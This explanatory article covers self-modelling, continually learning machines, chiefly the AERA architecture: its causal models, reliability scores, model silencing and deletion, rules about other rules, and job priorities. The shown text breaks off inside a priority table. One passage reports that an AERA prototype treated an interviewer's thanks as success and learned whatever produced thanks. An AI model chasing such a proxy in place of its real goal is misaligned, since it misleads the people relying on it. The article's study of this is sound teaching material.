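# Machines that learn on the job by modelling themselves and their environment

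## What does it mean to learn on the job, and why would a machine model itself?

A machine learns on the job if it keeps improving its knowledge and behaviour while doing the work it was built to do. Research on such machines comes from robotics, the study of reasoning systems and, more recently, work on language models. In *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues (2013) described the aim as a machine that gets better at pursuing its goals "by modeling itself and its environment as experience accumulates". The model of the environment, or world model, is whatever a system uses to predict how its environment will change, whether or not the system acts. The self-model is whatever it uses to predict facts about itself: its body, its chances of success or its own computation. Either model can be simple. A single number in a database is a self-model if the system uses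 it to predict its own performance, and the definition does not imply consciousness.

Take a delivery robot with two routes to the same door. One route goes over a ramp and takes 10 minutes, but a failure on the ramp costs 40 extra minutes, because somebody has to come and free the robot. The other route takes 20 minutes and is safe. If *p* is the robot's chance of getting over the ramp, the ramp route takes on average

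10 + 40 × (1 − *p*) minutes.

The factory measured *p* at 0.95 on new robots. At that value, the ramp route averages 12 minutes and is clearly the better choice. But this robot has worn wheels, and its own record on the ramp is 0.6. That raises the average to 26 minutes, so the robot should take the safe route. (The two routes break even at 0.75.) The decision reverses only because *p* is lower for this robot, since the building and the goal are the same.

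As the example also shows, a goal-directed system is one that picks actions because it predicts they will serve a goal, so a new prediction can change the action without changing the goal. A robot with the fixed rule "take the ramp" would keep getting stuck.

Real robots have done something close to this. *The STRANDS Project* (Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues, 2016) describes mobile robots that monitored an office building in Tewkesbury, England, and assisted staff and residents at a care home for the elderly in Vienna. Over four deployments they ran for 104 days and covered 116 km. Each robot had a map of places joined by route segments, and it logged how long each trip along a segment took and whether it succeeded. From those logs the software estimated each segment's chance of success and duration at the time of travel, then planned routes that favoured quick and reliable segments. The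 article reports no run with this learning switched off, so it is hard to say how much time the robots saved, but it does show why the designers wanted them to learn. The designers had written recovery routines for the failures they expected, and the routine for a robot stuck on carpet, which drove the motors harder, worked 16 times in the 2015 deployments and failed 247 times.

Once the delivery robot switches to the safe route, it adds no more evidence about the ramp to its record. If a technician fits new wheels, the estimate stays at 0.6 and the robot wastes eight minutes a trip until something makes it try the ramp again. Hawes and colleagues faced the same trade-off between acting on current estimates and gathering new evidence when their care-home robot had to decide where to offer information. Its schedule included both places where people were likely to use the screen and places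 where the predictions were still uncertain.

### Frozen systems and systems that keep learning

An underspecified setting is an environment or task that the designers could not fully describe in advance. An ordinary factory can be one. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, used data from Bosch, where 25 product configurations appeared over five years. The predictive maintenance models had to learn each new configuration without losing accuracy on older ones still in use. Retraining from scratch on all the historical data is often infeasible in such factories because the machines generate too much of it. Continual learning methods lowered cost-related indicators by more than 40% relative to the alternatives, which included ordinary fine-tuning and a separate model for each configuration.

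Engineers train, test and freeze most machine-learning systems before releasing them, so the systems do not learn from use. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, point out that an AI agent that resolves a difficult customer request today therefore starts from scratch when the same request arrives tomorrow.

There are still good reasons to freeze a system. New training can overwrite old knowledge, which is called catastrophic forgetting, and every update requires new evaluation and safety checks. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, think the checks are the real obstacle. Benchmark reports, security reviews and integration tests all refer to one exact file, and ordinary retraining produces a different one. Their method lets a released language model absorb new facts while keeping the original file exactly recoverable, but they state that the original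 validation does not transfer to the updated model. Freezing a system therefore keeps the version in use identical to the one the testers examined, and a learning system gives that up.

A system learns on the job if, as a whole, it acts differently because of what happened to it in use. This doesn't require changing a neural network's weights, the numbers that training sets. Tablan and colleagues kept an agent's weights fixed and gave it an external memory for lessons from earlier attempts. On a set of simulated banking tasks, success rose to 1.6 times the baseline when the agent learned only whether it had succeeded, and to 2.6 times when it also received corrections after failures. The three researchers work for The Memory Company and were testing their own memory system. The STRANDS robots' planning program also stayed fixed while their database grew.

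Several prominent researchers regard the frozen approach as a basic limitation of current AI. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, argue that current models lack the human ability to learn autonomously, and propose an architecture that switches between learning by observation and learning by action according to signals it generates internally. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises a related argument that David Silver and Richard Sutton made in 2025, that an agent's data must keep improving as its abilities do, and only its own experience can supply such data. In *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed add what they call the big world hypothesis. They argue that the world is far more complex than any agent in it, so every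 agent relies on approximations that need continual updating. Sutton and Javed have an interest in this argument, having founded a company to build agents that learn this way. Still, the delivery robot is a small example of their point, because the factory's 0.95 was a good approximation only until the wheels wore down.

### Three things a self-model can be about

The robot's success rate is only one kind of self-knowledge. A machine's self-model can describe its body and the effects of its commands, its competence, or its own computation, and a machine can have any one of these models without the others.

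If a robot's software commands the wheels to advance one metre but the worn tyres slip, the robot might move only 80 centimetres. A robot that predicts 80 centimetres has a better model of its body than one that predicts a metre. Nivel and colleagues made such modelling a requirement. Their system must be able to model its devices well enough to predict or recognise their failures, and a motor must report the command it actually applied, which may differ from the one it received.

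Competence is the chance of success at a task. The figure of 0.6 describes the competence of this robot on this ramp, not of the robot alone. It also doesn't identify the cause of the failures. Bald tyres, a wet surface or a badly placed doormat could each produce the same number, so the robot can infer little from it about a second ramp. *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (2021) proposes an alternative to such location-by-location statistics. The robot learns, during deployment, to predict failures caused by errors in its own perception, without anyone listing the sources of failure beforehand. The method is meant for places the robot has not visited before, and in simulation it outperformed a baseline that relied on failure frequencies.

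A model of computation covers what the system is running and what resources that takes. A robot that can predict its own planning time can settle for a rougher plan if comparing all the routes would take four seconds and a trolley will block the corridor in two. Nivel and colleagues require the system to produce explicit traces of its operation and process them as internal inputs, in the same way as sensor data, so that it can lower the priority of some goals and spend its processor time on the most urgent ones.

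In the worn robot, the trouble lies in the body and shows up as a drop in competence. A success counter is enough to make it avoid the ramp it knows. To expect trouble on a ramp it has never tried, it would need some model of the slipping tyres as well. (Whether every capable agent must, as a matter of theory, contain a model is a separate question.)

### Why the machine cannot wait for certainty

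If the robot's record of 0.6 comes from six successes in ten attempts, it is only weak evidence that the true success rate is below the break-even point of 0.75. A robot with a true rate of 0.75 would do that badly or worse about 22% of the time. Sixty successes in a hundred attempts would leave little doubt, since a robot at the break-even rate would do that badly or worse less than once in a thousand such series. But if the true rate is 0.6, each attempt takes an average of six minutes longer than the safe route. A hundred attempts would waste ten hours, and the wheels would keep wearing during that time.

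Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, treats this predicament as the normal condition of an intelligent system. *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019) defines intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. The assumption behind the definition, which he abbreviates to AIKR, has three parts. The system is finite, so its speed and memory are roughly constant and it has to manage them. It works in real time, so new tasks can arrive at any moment, each with some time pressure. And it is open, meaning that there is no limit on the content of what it may learn or have to do, including facts that contradict its beliefs and tasks that exceed its skills.

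A system that is open to new observations cannot be certain of its predictions, because the next observation may contradict even one that past experience supports well. Under time pressure, it also cannot guarantee the best possible plan, because it must skip some possibilities, including ones it knows to be relevant, and a better plan may be among them. Wang treats a solution's value as falling with time, so a correct answer can arrive too late to be worth anything.

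This condition requires more than limits, which every computer has. The economist Herbert Simon had long since described human decisions in terms of "bounded rationality", but Wang objects that a bounded system can still have enough knowledge and time for its tasks if it accepts no others. Ordinary software works this way, according to his online book *A General Theory of Intelligence*. If an algorithm takes three seconds to solve a problem, the user usually gets nothing after two seconds and no better answer by waiting longer than three. Wang acknowledges partial remedies, such as "anytime" algorithms, which keep improving an answer until something interrupts them, but he objects that few designs assume throughout that knowledge and time are insufficient.

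Adaptation, on this account, is the attempt to adjust to past experience, whether or not it succeeds. The adjustment helps only if the future resembles the past in the relevant ways. Wang acknowledges that a fixed program is usually simpler and more efficient in a stable environment, and that nothing works in a completely unpredictable one. Learning helps between these extremes, when the environment changes but not too fast. Nivel and colleagues similarly assume that their system's environment may enter states that nobody has observed before, but must stay regular long enough for the system to notice recurring patterns.

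Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, reject resource limits as part of the definition. *A General Theory of Intelligence* reports their argument that an enormously powerful machine would not stop being intelligent because it had computing power to spare. Wang answers that systems with limited and unlimited resources differ in kind, and that adding resources to a limited system does not necessarily turn it into an unlimited one. Matthew Crosby and Henry Shevlin's reply to Wang, *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, is milder in its criticism, suggesting that success at tasks should count for somewhat more. Their point seems more important for a machine with a job to do, since the owner of a delivery robot wants parcels delivered, not just well-founded attempts to deliver them. But both disputes concern the word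 "intelligence", so one can reject Wang's definition and still accept his assumption as a fair description of the conditions in which a deployed machine works.

### Where the aim comes from

Nivel and colleagues accepted both. Their technical report, which Reykjavik University published in December 2013, came out of HUMANOBS, a European project on robots that learn social skills by observation. They took the assumption from Wang's *The assumptions on knowledge and resources in models of rationality* (2011), which holds that minor revisions cannot make the traditional models of rationality fit such conditions. They concluded from this assumption that one can expect only a "best effort" from a machine, never optimal behaviour.

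They were thinking of controllers for machinery, such as robots, cars, power grids and industrial plants. They thought engineers of the time could build a good controller only if the environment and the ways of achieving the mission could be specified beforehand. The report names four things that existing methods therefore failed to provide. A system should operate effectively in an environment that its designers only partly know. It should be general enough to reconsider how it fulfils its mission when unexpected constraints appear, as a delivery robot might by leaving its parcels at reception if the only lift broke down. It should cope with significantly complex environments. And it should degrade gracefully, continuing to work towards its main goals as time, memory or processing power runs short.

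Programmers could not write all the necessary knowledge by hand, so the machine would have to acquire most of it after leaving the lab. Nivel and colleagues listed nine requirements for such a machine. Two of these are that it must model its environment and itself. Modelling its environment lets it learn new skills and relearn old ones that no longer fit. Modelling itself lets it predict its own reactions and whether they will succeed, and match its activity to its available resources. They excluded missions that demand strictly deterministic behaviour, because a system that learns continually may respond differently when the same situation recurs. They designed AERA, the Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture, to meet these requirements. It grows its knowledge from a small starting program called a seed.

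The report calls the four shortcomings "unaddressable" by the engineering methods of its day. That was too sweeping, at least for partly known environments. Within three years the STRANDS robots, running a good deal of standard software, were working for weeks at a time in buildings where their designers could not fully anticipate what would happen day to day. But people had made the robots' maps of places by hand, and what the robots learned about navigation helped them choose among routes on those maps. Hawes and colleagues describe nothing like a robot reconsidering how to fulfil its mission.

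Thórisson (2020), in *Seed-Programmed Autonomous General Learning*, later restated the aim with more emphasis on error. A learner's first knowledge of a new situation will be incomplete and very probably wrong in places. To correct that knowledge, the learner has to inspect it and change small parts without disturbing the rest, so the knowledge must be structured in a way that allows inspection.

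## How does the AERA architecture learn from experience?

AERA keeps most of its knowledge in small, separate rules called causal models, each linking a pattern of events to a later one. Nivel and colleagues expected a deployed system to hold thousands of them, most of them learned. A fixed program called the executive runs the models, checks their predictions and builds new ones when something happens that they did not predict.

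### The seed

Before a robot arm can learn anything about the cubes on a table in front of it, it needs a goal, some commands to try and some categories for describing what its sensors pick up. The designers supply all of these in the seed.

The goal comes from a drive, which typically describes a state that no sensor can detect. Nivel and colleagues give the example "keep operating successfully". The designers therefore also write a top-level model by hand, which links the drive to something observable, such as a reward from the owner. *Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture*, a companion report by Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues (2013), gives the similar case of a machine that should stay in good condition. The machine's top-level model might state that having enough energy satisfies the drive, and the machine can measure its energy. Once the system has satisfied a drive, it generates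 the drive again within a set time, so it does not run out of things to do.

That hand-written link strongly affects what the system learns. In an early prototype, it connected the drive with an interviewer thanking an interviewee, so the system treated thanks as success and learned whatever seemed to lead to thanks.

The seed for the first experiment with the finished architecture contained four commands: move hand, grab, release and point at. Its categories covered types of object, colours, the roles of the people involved and speech. It also contained models of the commands' effects, for example that grabbing links a hand to an object. The prototype had to learn these effects from the results of motor babbling, in which hand-written programs gave it random goals for its own hand.

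The *Frequently Asked Questions* of OpenAERA, the open-source project that maintains the code, describes this starting knowledge as a "tiny amount of bootstrap code". The amount depends on the task. The prototype had to follow spoken instructions but could not learn words, so programmers wrote the code that parsed and produced sentences. That code had to refer by name to states the system had already learned, so the programmers re-coded those states by hand. Nivel and colleagues therefore report in the companion report that the prototype had learned 16 of its 21 models and states if the re-coded ones count as learned, and 8 if they do not.

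### Facts that expire

AERA records each observation as a fact, which consists of its content (such as "cube 1 is blue"), a likelihood between 0 and 1, and the time interval, in microseconds, during which the system takes the fact to hold. A counter-fact records that the system did not observe something during an interval. Facts may contradict each other, as when two readings of the same colour differ, and the system continues to work with both.

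Predictions and goals have the same form, with one fact inside another. In a prediction, the inner fact describes an event expected within a set interval, and in a goal it describes a state to achieve within one. The interval gives every prediction a deadline, after which the system can mark it right or wrong. Without a deadline, the system could never mark a prediction such as "the door will open" wrong, because the door might still open later.

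Several facts can also form a composite state, a pattern that holds when all its parts hold at the same time. Suppose the system predicts with likelihood 0.9 that its hand will be at a certain point from 0 to 200 milliseconds from now, and with likelihood 0.8 that a cube will be there from 100 to 300 milliseconds. The composite state "hand and cube at the same point" then holds from 100 to 200 milliseconds, where the intervals overlap. Its likelihood is 0.8, the lower of the two. This is the highest value the joint probability could have. If the two predictions were independent, both would come true only 72% of the time.

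### One model in two directions

The prototype's model of grabbing, put into words, looks like this:

grab command to hand H → hand H holds object X

H and X are variables, so the model applies to either hand and any object. The command on the left doesn't include an object. A second model, a pre-condition on the first, supplies the object by requiring X to be at the same position as the hand. Under a third model, an object in a hand will be wherever the hand is.

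The model turns an observation into a prediction when it is run forwards. If a grab command goes to the right hand while that hand is at the blue cube, the command matches the left pattern. The executive fills in the variables and predicts that the right hand will hold the blue cube by a certain time. This prediction matches the left pattern of the third model, which predicts that the cube will be wherever the hand is. The system can make the second prediction without waiting for the first to come true.

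The same model also runs backwards, turning a goal into a sub-goal. Suppose the goal is for the right hand to hold the blue cube, and the hand is at the other end of the table. The goal matches the right pattern of the grab model, but the model's pre-condition, that the hand and the cube are at the same position, is not met, so meeting it becomes the first sub-goal. This sub-goal matches the right pattern of a model of the move command, so the next sub-goal is a command that moves the hand to the cube. Once the hand is there, the grab model produces the grab command as a sub-goal, and the arm carries it out. Goals pass down from the drives towards commands, and predictions pass up from the sensors towards the drives.

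Backward reasoning can also explain what the system observes. If a person at the table is already holding a cube, that observation matches the right pattern too, and the system assumes that a grab came before it. It gives this assumption a likelihood below 1, because the person might have got the cube another way.

AERA uses the same rules for predicting and planning. *Towards a Programming Paradigm for Control Systems*, by Nivel and Thórisson, explains why: only predictions offer a clean test against reality. When a plan fails, the knowledge behind it may be sound, and the system may simply have picked a poor sub-goal from several possible ones. If planning had its own rules, the system would have no reliable way to correct them. With shared rules, every prediction tests the knowledge that the plans use. The argument assumes that a rule which predicts well is also a good guide to action,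 which is not always true, as the door chime example below will show.

There are often several ways to reach a goal, and some of them interfere with other goals. If the hand is already holding a sphere that must not fall, opening it to grab the cube would drop the sphere. The executive therefore simulates its options first. It spends half of a set period working backwards from the goal to possible sub-goals, and the other half working forwards from those sub-goals to their probable effects. It then cancels sub-goals that would defeat a more important goal and commits to the best of the rest.

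### How a surprise becomes a model

In the main 2013 design, learning starts when a prediction fails or when the system achieves a goal that no model predicted it would achieve. Nivel and Thórisson add a third trigger, any change of state that no model predicted. The published checklist of functions for the current code, OpenAERA, has ticks for learning from state changes and from failed predictions, but not for learning from the unexpected achievement of an ordinary goal.

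That case is still the clearest example of the method. Suppose the arm's goal is to have a ball at the 20-centimetre mark on the table, and it has no model of how balls roll. Somebody nudges the ball, and it rolls to the mark.

From the moment the goal arises, a small program collects inputs that might turn out to matter. The companion report describes a buffer that discards inputs after a time limit, which Nivel and colleagues set at five seconds for conversation. It keeps only inputs that share some value with the goal, here the identity of the ball. (A second kind of buffer relaxes this rule, because an alarm that precedes a flashing light shares no value with it.)

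When the goal's deadline arrives, the executive looks for a cause. It first checks whether a model had predicted the success, in which case there is nothing to learn. Otherwise, it discards inputs that have already triggered a model or already belong to a composite state, and sorts the rest by time. In the main report by Nivel and colleagues, it then builds a candidate model from each remaining input, while in the companion version it tries only the most recent one.

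Say that two facts remain, both from 0.2 seconds before the ball reached the mark: the ball was at 10 centimetres, and it was moving at 50 centimetres per second. They hold at the same time, so the executive joins them into a composite state and makes it the left pattern. The ball at 20 centimetres becomes the right pattern. The executive then replaces the particular values with variables:

object X at position P₀ with speed V at time T₀ → object X at position P₁ at time T₁

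In this form the model is no use for prediction, because nothing determines P₁ or T₁. The executive has to find equations that tie them to the variables on the left, and it does so by trying a short list of linear templates on the observed numbers. One of them fits, since 20 = 10 + 50 × 0.2:

P₁ = P₀ + V × 0.2, with T₁ = T₀ + 0.2

The executive also stores the inverse, V = (P₁ − P₀) / 0.2, for planning. If the ball is at 10 centimetres and the goal is to have it at 30 in 0.2 seconds, the sub-goal is a speed of 100 centimetres per second.

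If no template supplies a missing value, the executive uses the next older input to build a second model that passes the value to the first, as the position rule supplies the object for the grab model. The executive deletes any model that leaves the deadline of its prediction undetermined, because nobody could check such a prediction.

Other templates on the list fit the single observation just as well, including multiplication by a constant and addition of a constant, since 20 is both 2 × 10 and 10 + 10. Only further cases can separate these equations. For a ball at 30 centimetres moving at 20 centimetres per second, the law of motion predicts 34 centimetres, multiplication predicts 60 and addition predicts 40. So the method can extract a correct law of motion from one example, but it can just as easily extract a wrong one, and the system cannot tell which it has from that example alone.

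The new model is also very general, because it came from one ball but applies to anything with a position and a speed, including a cup that slides a little way and stops. The two 2013 reports handle this differently. In the main one, the system records the cases where the model worked or failed and turns them into pre-conditions. In the companion report, by Nivel and colleagues, each model starts with a narrow range around the values it came from. When an input falls outside the range, the model makes a trial prediction that is hidden from the rest of the system. A failed trial does not count against the model, but a successful one widens the range. A rule learned from one slow ball would therefore extend to faster balls only as trial predictions succeeded.

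When a prediction fails, AERA builds a new model that describes the exception. If a gripper slips off a wet cube, for instance, the system looks for a condition that preceded the failure and builds a rule that blocks the grab model whenever that condition recurs. The original model still applies to dry cubes.

*Causal Generalization via Goal-Driven Analogy* (Sheikhlar and Thórisson, 2024) describes an extension that lets AERA make new models starting from a goal instead of a surprise. OpenAERA's standard planner can use a model only if the situation matches all of its conditions, so it can't apply a rule for grasping a large cube to a large sphere. The extension starts from a goal that fits the old rule and drops the condition that doesn't match, in this case the shape. It then lowers the new rule's confidence in proportion to the mismatch. If three of four conditions match and the old rule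 had a confidence of 0.8, the new one starts at 0.6. The arm then tests the new rule by trying to grasp the sphere.

### What comes first counts as the cause

AERA's searches through recent inputs all rely on one heuristic, which Nivel and colleagues state as "time precedence indicates causality". They acknowledge that this is much closer to guessing than to proving. For example, if a lorry passes just before a nudged ball moves, the lorry is as good a candidate for the cause as the nudge.

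The next time a lorry passes, the ball will probably stay put, the model's prediction will fail, and AERA will downgrade the model. Nivel and Thórisson acknowledge that the heuristic produces many faulty models, and they rely on this kind of revision to remove them. In their pilot tests, some of the models captured real causal relationships.

Revision is much less effective when two events share a common cause. Suppose a visitor presses a button outside a building, which sounds a chime at once and opens the door two seconds later. A robot inside, whose goal is to get the door open, cannot see the button. It hears the chime and then finds the door open, so it builds the model "chime → door opens". This model is an excellent predictor. As long as nobody changes the wiring, the door will open after every chime from the button, and the model's record will keep improving.

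Running the same model backwards yields the sub-goal of sounding the chime. If the robot plays a recording of the chime through its own loudspeaker, the door stays shut. The failed prediction lowers the model's score a little and sets off another search. This search may well produce an exception, a second rule that the door does not open when the robot has just played the recording. Together the two rules would predict correctly in both situations, but the robot would still know nothing about the button.

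Seeing the button might not help the robot either. If it had already learned that pressing the button sounds the chime, the press would trigger that model. The search discards inputs that have triggered a model, so it would discard the press and keep the chime as the candidate cause. The robot could still open the door by pressing the button to sound the chime, so the mistake would matter only if the chime broke.

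To tell whether one event causes another or only precedes it, a system generally has to intervene, preferably at times that don't depend on anything else in the situation. Motor babbling does this for the system's own commands. If the arm grabs at random times, a hidden factor is unlikely to be causing both the command and its result. But the designers had to write goals for the babbling by hand and inject them at strategic moments, so Nivel and colleagues did not allow it in the system they used for their main experiments. They list the lack of curiosity and the difficulty of finding hidden causes among the design's limitations. The word "causal" therefore describes how AERA uses its models to guide action more than anything it has established about them.

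### Reliability and likelihood

After making a prediction, the executive checks for evidence during the predicted interval. If there is evidence both for and against, the item with the highest likelihood determines the outcome. If there is none by the deadline, the prediction fails. The system therefore also records a failure when it was too busy to process the evidence, but it lowers the likelihood of the resulting counter-fact to allow for what it may have missed.

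These results determine a model's reliability:

reliability = correct predictions / (total predictions + 1)

AERA calculates a model's reliability by dividing its number of successes by one more than its number of trials. A model with one success in one trial has a reliability of 1/2, and one with nine successes in ten trials has 9/11, or about 0.82. Adding one to the number of trials has the same effect as adding one failure to every model's record. This lowers the reliability of a new model a lot but barely changes that of a model with many trials, since 900 successes in 1,000 trials give 0.899 instead of 0.9.

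A new model starts with a low reliability, so it hardly affects behaviour until it has built up some evidence. Nivel and colleagues rely on this when they argue that the system can add new models freely. With a plain success rate, a model that had been right in its only prediction would score 1 and outrank a model that had been right 900 times in 1,000. Sheikhlar and Thórisson define confidence as the plain success rate in their 2024 account, so their formula seems to lack this safeguard.

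When a prediction or goal depends on several models in a row, AERA multiplies their reliabilities to get its likelihood. An observation at the start of a chain has likelihood 1, and the programmer sets the likelihood of a drive. Starting from an observation, three models that each have a reliability of 0.9 give a likelihood of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. Likelihood therefore falls quickly as chains get longer, which Nivel and Thórisson consider useful because only the best models' predictions then reach the drives.

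But the multiplication assumes that the models fail independently. Suppose the arm has separate models for moving to a cube, gripping it and lifting it, and each has a success rate of 0.9 across a variety of tasks. If every failure comes from a weak power supply that disables all three functions one day in ten, the whole sequence works on the other nine days, so its true chance of success is 0.9. AERA would calculate 0.73. For a sequence of ten such steps, AERA would calculate 0.35, while the true chance would still be 0.9. The system could then reject a long plan in favour of a short one that is less likely to succeed.

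The error can also go the other way. If the three failures always fall on different days, the sequence works only 70% of the time. An accurate calculation would use each model's success rate on the occasions when the earlier steps have worked. AERA partly accounts for this, because when a prediction fails, the executive cancels any predictions that depended on it. But a model's reliability is still a single number drawn from all the circumstances in which the model has run, and most of those may have had nothing to do with the current plan.

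### Silencing, deletion and slow unlearning

The executive uses two reliability thresholds to handle models that perform badly. When a model's reliability drops below the first, the executive silences it, which means the model no longer produces sub-goals and active models cannot use its predictions. The silenced model still makes predictions, and the executive still checks them. If these predictions bring its reliability back above the first threshold, the model becomes active again. If its reliability drops below the second, lower threshold, the executive deletes it.

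Suppose the thresholds are 0.5 and 0.3, chosen only for illustration, and the model has nine successes in ten trials. After eight straight failures, its record is 9 in 18 and its reliability is 9/19, or 0.47, so it falls silent. Two correct silent predictions would raise its reliability to 11/21, or 0.52, and reinstate it. If it instead failed twelve more times, its reliability would drop to 9/31, or 0.29, and the executive would delete it.

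Silent predictions let the system retest a model without letting it do damage, and this works well for events that happen whether or not the system acts. A silenced rule about when the door opens is tested whenever somebody uses the door, but a silenced rule about the system's own actions may go untested. If the grab model is silenced because of a faulty gripper, it stops generating grab commands, and after the repair it has nothing to predict unless another model or a new goal leads to a grab. The delivery robot that still avoids the ramp after getting new wheels has the same problem.

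A single coincidence can create a model, so the same coincidence can create it again after the executive deletes it. OpenAERA therefore lists a function that uses deleted models to prevent the system from re-creating them.

A more serious weakness is that the reliability formula gives the oldest trial as much weight as the latest. The more experience a model has, the longer its reliability takes to reflect a change in the world. The table shows how many failures in a row would bring the reliability below 0.5.

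| Record so far | Reliability | Straight failures needed to fall below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 success in 1 trial | 0.50 | 1 |
| 9 in 10 | 0.82 | 8 |
| 90 in 100 | 0.89 | 80 |
| 900 in 1,000 | 0.90 | 800 |

If a robot uses the last of these models ten times a day and a change in the world makes the model fail from then on, the system will keep relying on it for 80 days unless it learns an exception first. A model that starts working again can be just as slow to recover, because it needs a long run of successes to outweigh a long run of failures.

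Nivel and colleagues describe a remedy for this inertia in a footnote. Whenever a model's reliability changes, the executive also computes a temporary reliability from a fixed number of trials, set as a system parameter, and a "commensurate" number of successes. It uses this temporary figure to decide whether to silence or reinstate the model. The remedy depends on how the commensurate number is calculated, which the footnote does not explain. Recent trials would have to count for more, because scaling down the whole record in proportion would leave the rate just as slow to change. A record of 900 successes in 1,000 trials would become 9 in 10, and after another failure it would become about 8.99 in 10.

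In the companion report, Nivel and colleagues treat models with a long record of success differently. If such a model's success rate drops below the threshold, the system attributes the drop to a change in circumstances rather than a fault in the model. It deactivates the model without lowering its rating further, keeps feeding it inputs in the background, and reactivates it when its predictions come true again. A robot that moved from carpet to tiles for a month would still have its rules for carpet when it returned. The method preserves old knowledge, but it does not help the system detect the change of floor any sooner, because the success rate must first fall below the threshold.

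## How does AERA model and manage its own operation?

AERA learns about its own rules using the same mechanisms it uses to learn about cubes and doors. Whenever a causal model makes a prediction, the executive writes a record of the model, the input that triggered it and the resulting prediction. Nivel and colleagues call this record an instantiated model. It is an internal input, meaning an observation of the system's own operation. Like a camera reading, it enters memory as a fact with a time interval, so other models can respond to it and the system can build new models from it.

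The executive also supplies other internal inputs, reporting the success or failure of goals and predictions, the creation of new models, and the facts that went into each composite state. At regular intervals, it also measures how well the system is keeping up with its work.

### Rules about other rules

Either side of a causal model can contain a record of another model's run. When the record is on the right, the model is a pre-condition, such as the grab model's requirement that the hand and the cube be in the same place. A negative pre-condition, such as the exception for wet cubes, predicts that the other model will fail.

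When the record is on the left, the model is a post-condition, which predicts what follows from the other model's run. For example, a robot could learn that its other jobs start to miss their deadlines whenever a particular model runs and sets off a long chain of inferences. The executive also records when a model finds a matching input but can't run because the situation doesn't meet its pre-conditions. A post-condition can use that record too. If a robot is waiting at a bus stop and its model for recognising the right bus finds a bus but can't run, the robot can predict that it will still be waiting in five minutes.

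Before letting a model run normally, the executive compares the likelihoods of the model's strongest positive and strongest negative pre-conditions. If the negative one is more likely, or no positive one applies, the model makes only a silent prediction. If that prediction comes true, the pre-conditions were too strict, and the unexpected success triggers a search for better ones.

OpenAERA calls positive pre-conditions weak requirements and negative ones strong requirements. According to its checklist of functions, the system can rate both kinds, but it can test and reinstate only weak requirements after silencing them. The checklist also doesn't credit it with the ability to act to find out which of two conflicting requirements is right, so the current code has to wait for events to settle the conflict.

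### Learning when a rule about buses works

Nivel and colleagues illustrate the method with a system that needs to get to Reykjavik University. It starts with the rule that any bus will go there, whatever its colour, line number or licence plate. This rule is too general, so the system observes four buses to learn when the rule works.

| Bus | Did the rule work? | New general condition |
|---|---|---|
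| Yellow, line 19, SX445 | Yes | None yet |
| Yellow, line 19, KH203 | Yes | The rule works for any yellow 19 |
| Yellow, line 14, PK238 | No | None yet |
| Yellow, line 15, UH714 | No | The rule fails for any yellow bus |

After the first success, the system stores the exact description of the bus as a positive pre-condition. This is too specific to be much use, because the next bus will have a different plate. The second bus matches the first in colour and line number, so the system adds a condition with a variable in place of the plate. It keeps the exact descriptions as competing conditions in case the plate turns out to matter. The system processes the two failures in the same way, but these buses share only their colour, so the resulting condition covers every yellow bus.

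AERA also rates conditions by reliability, again adding one to the number of trials. After two buses, the condition for yellow 19s has a reliability of 2/3. After four, the condition for all yellow buses has a reliability of 2/5, because it covers four buses and is correct for two. Nivel and colleagues then also recalculate the figure for yellow 19s and get 2/5. This is odd, since buses on lines 14 and 15 are not evidence against a condition about line 19. The ordinary reliability formula, which counts only a model's own predictions, would have kept the figure at 2/3.

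Both conditions score 2/5 and the next yellow 19 fits both, so the scores don't determine what to expect from it. Because yellow 19s are a special case of yellow buses, the system treats them as an exception by creating another model that blocks the general condition for them. Together, the conditions now mean "yellow buses don't go to the university, except the 19". If later buses follow this rule, the exact descriptions will perform poorly or go unused, and the system will drop them.

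The system cannot tell from these four buses whether colour matters, because all of them were yellow. If a blue 19 arrives, no positive pre-condition fits it, so the rule makes only a silent prediction. If that bus goes to the university, the system can replace the colour with a variable too. Starting with the line number would have made this step unnecessary, but nothing in the system's experience so far singles out that feature.

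The conditions also affect planning. Once the plate has become a variable, sub-goals about the plate have an expected value of zero, so the system looks only for the right colour and line number. The original rule can't run without a plate, so the success is unexpected when the bus reaches the university. The system then learns a new rule that leaves out the plate. According to Nivel and colleagues, this single rule replaces four models and needs less computing time. Learning from unexpected success is not ticked on OpenAERA's checklist.

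These conditions are the simplest self-model in AERA. The original rule predicts where a bus will go, and the conditions predict whether the rule will be right. In this example, "my rule works for yellow 19s" leads to the same predictions as "yellow 19s go to the university", but keeping the condition separate lets the system rate it and drop it without changing the rule. A condition can also refer to the system itself. A rule for catching a ball might fail whenever the system is too busy to process camera images on time, and no rule about balls alone could capture that.

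### Choosing what to compute first

A system with thousands of models rarely has time to apply all of them to everything it observes. AERA turns each match between an input and a program into a job, which is a request for that program to process that input. Jobs are small, and AERA never interrupts one that has started. The processor's threads always take the waiting job with the highest priority, and AERA recalculates priorities frequently.

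The calculation starts with how soon an input will expire:

urgency = 1 − time left / (longest time left for any input + *U*)

*U* is a positive constant, which ensures that even the input with the latest deadline has some urgency. The next step brings in likelihood:

expected value = urgency × likelihood

A goal's likelihood also depends on any predictions that the goal will come about some other way. If the robot predicts that somebody is about to open a door, its own goal of opening the door loses value.

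The priority of a job then depends on both the input and the model that would process it:

priority = utility of the model × expected value of the input

If the job is to plan, the model's utility is the expected value of its most valuable prediction so far, divided by the highest such value for any model. If the job is to predict, AERA does the same calculation with the most valuable unachieved goal the model has produced. AERA therefore focuses its predictions on matters that affect its goals, and its planning on models whose predictions are currently likely and urgent.

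Suppose the delivery robot runs on AERA and has two goals: to catch a lift that leaves in 20 seconds and to reach its charger within 90 seconds. No other input has a later deadline, and *U* is 10 seconds. The likelihoods and utilities below are invented for illustration.

| | Catch the lift | Reach the charger |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 − 20/100 = 0.8 | 1 − 90/100 = 0.1 |
| Likelihood | 0.5 | 0.9 |
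| Expected value | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Utility of the model | 0.5 | 1.0 |
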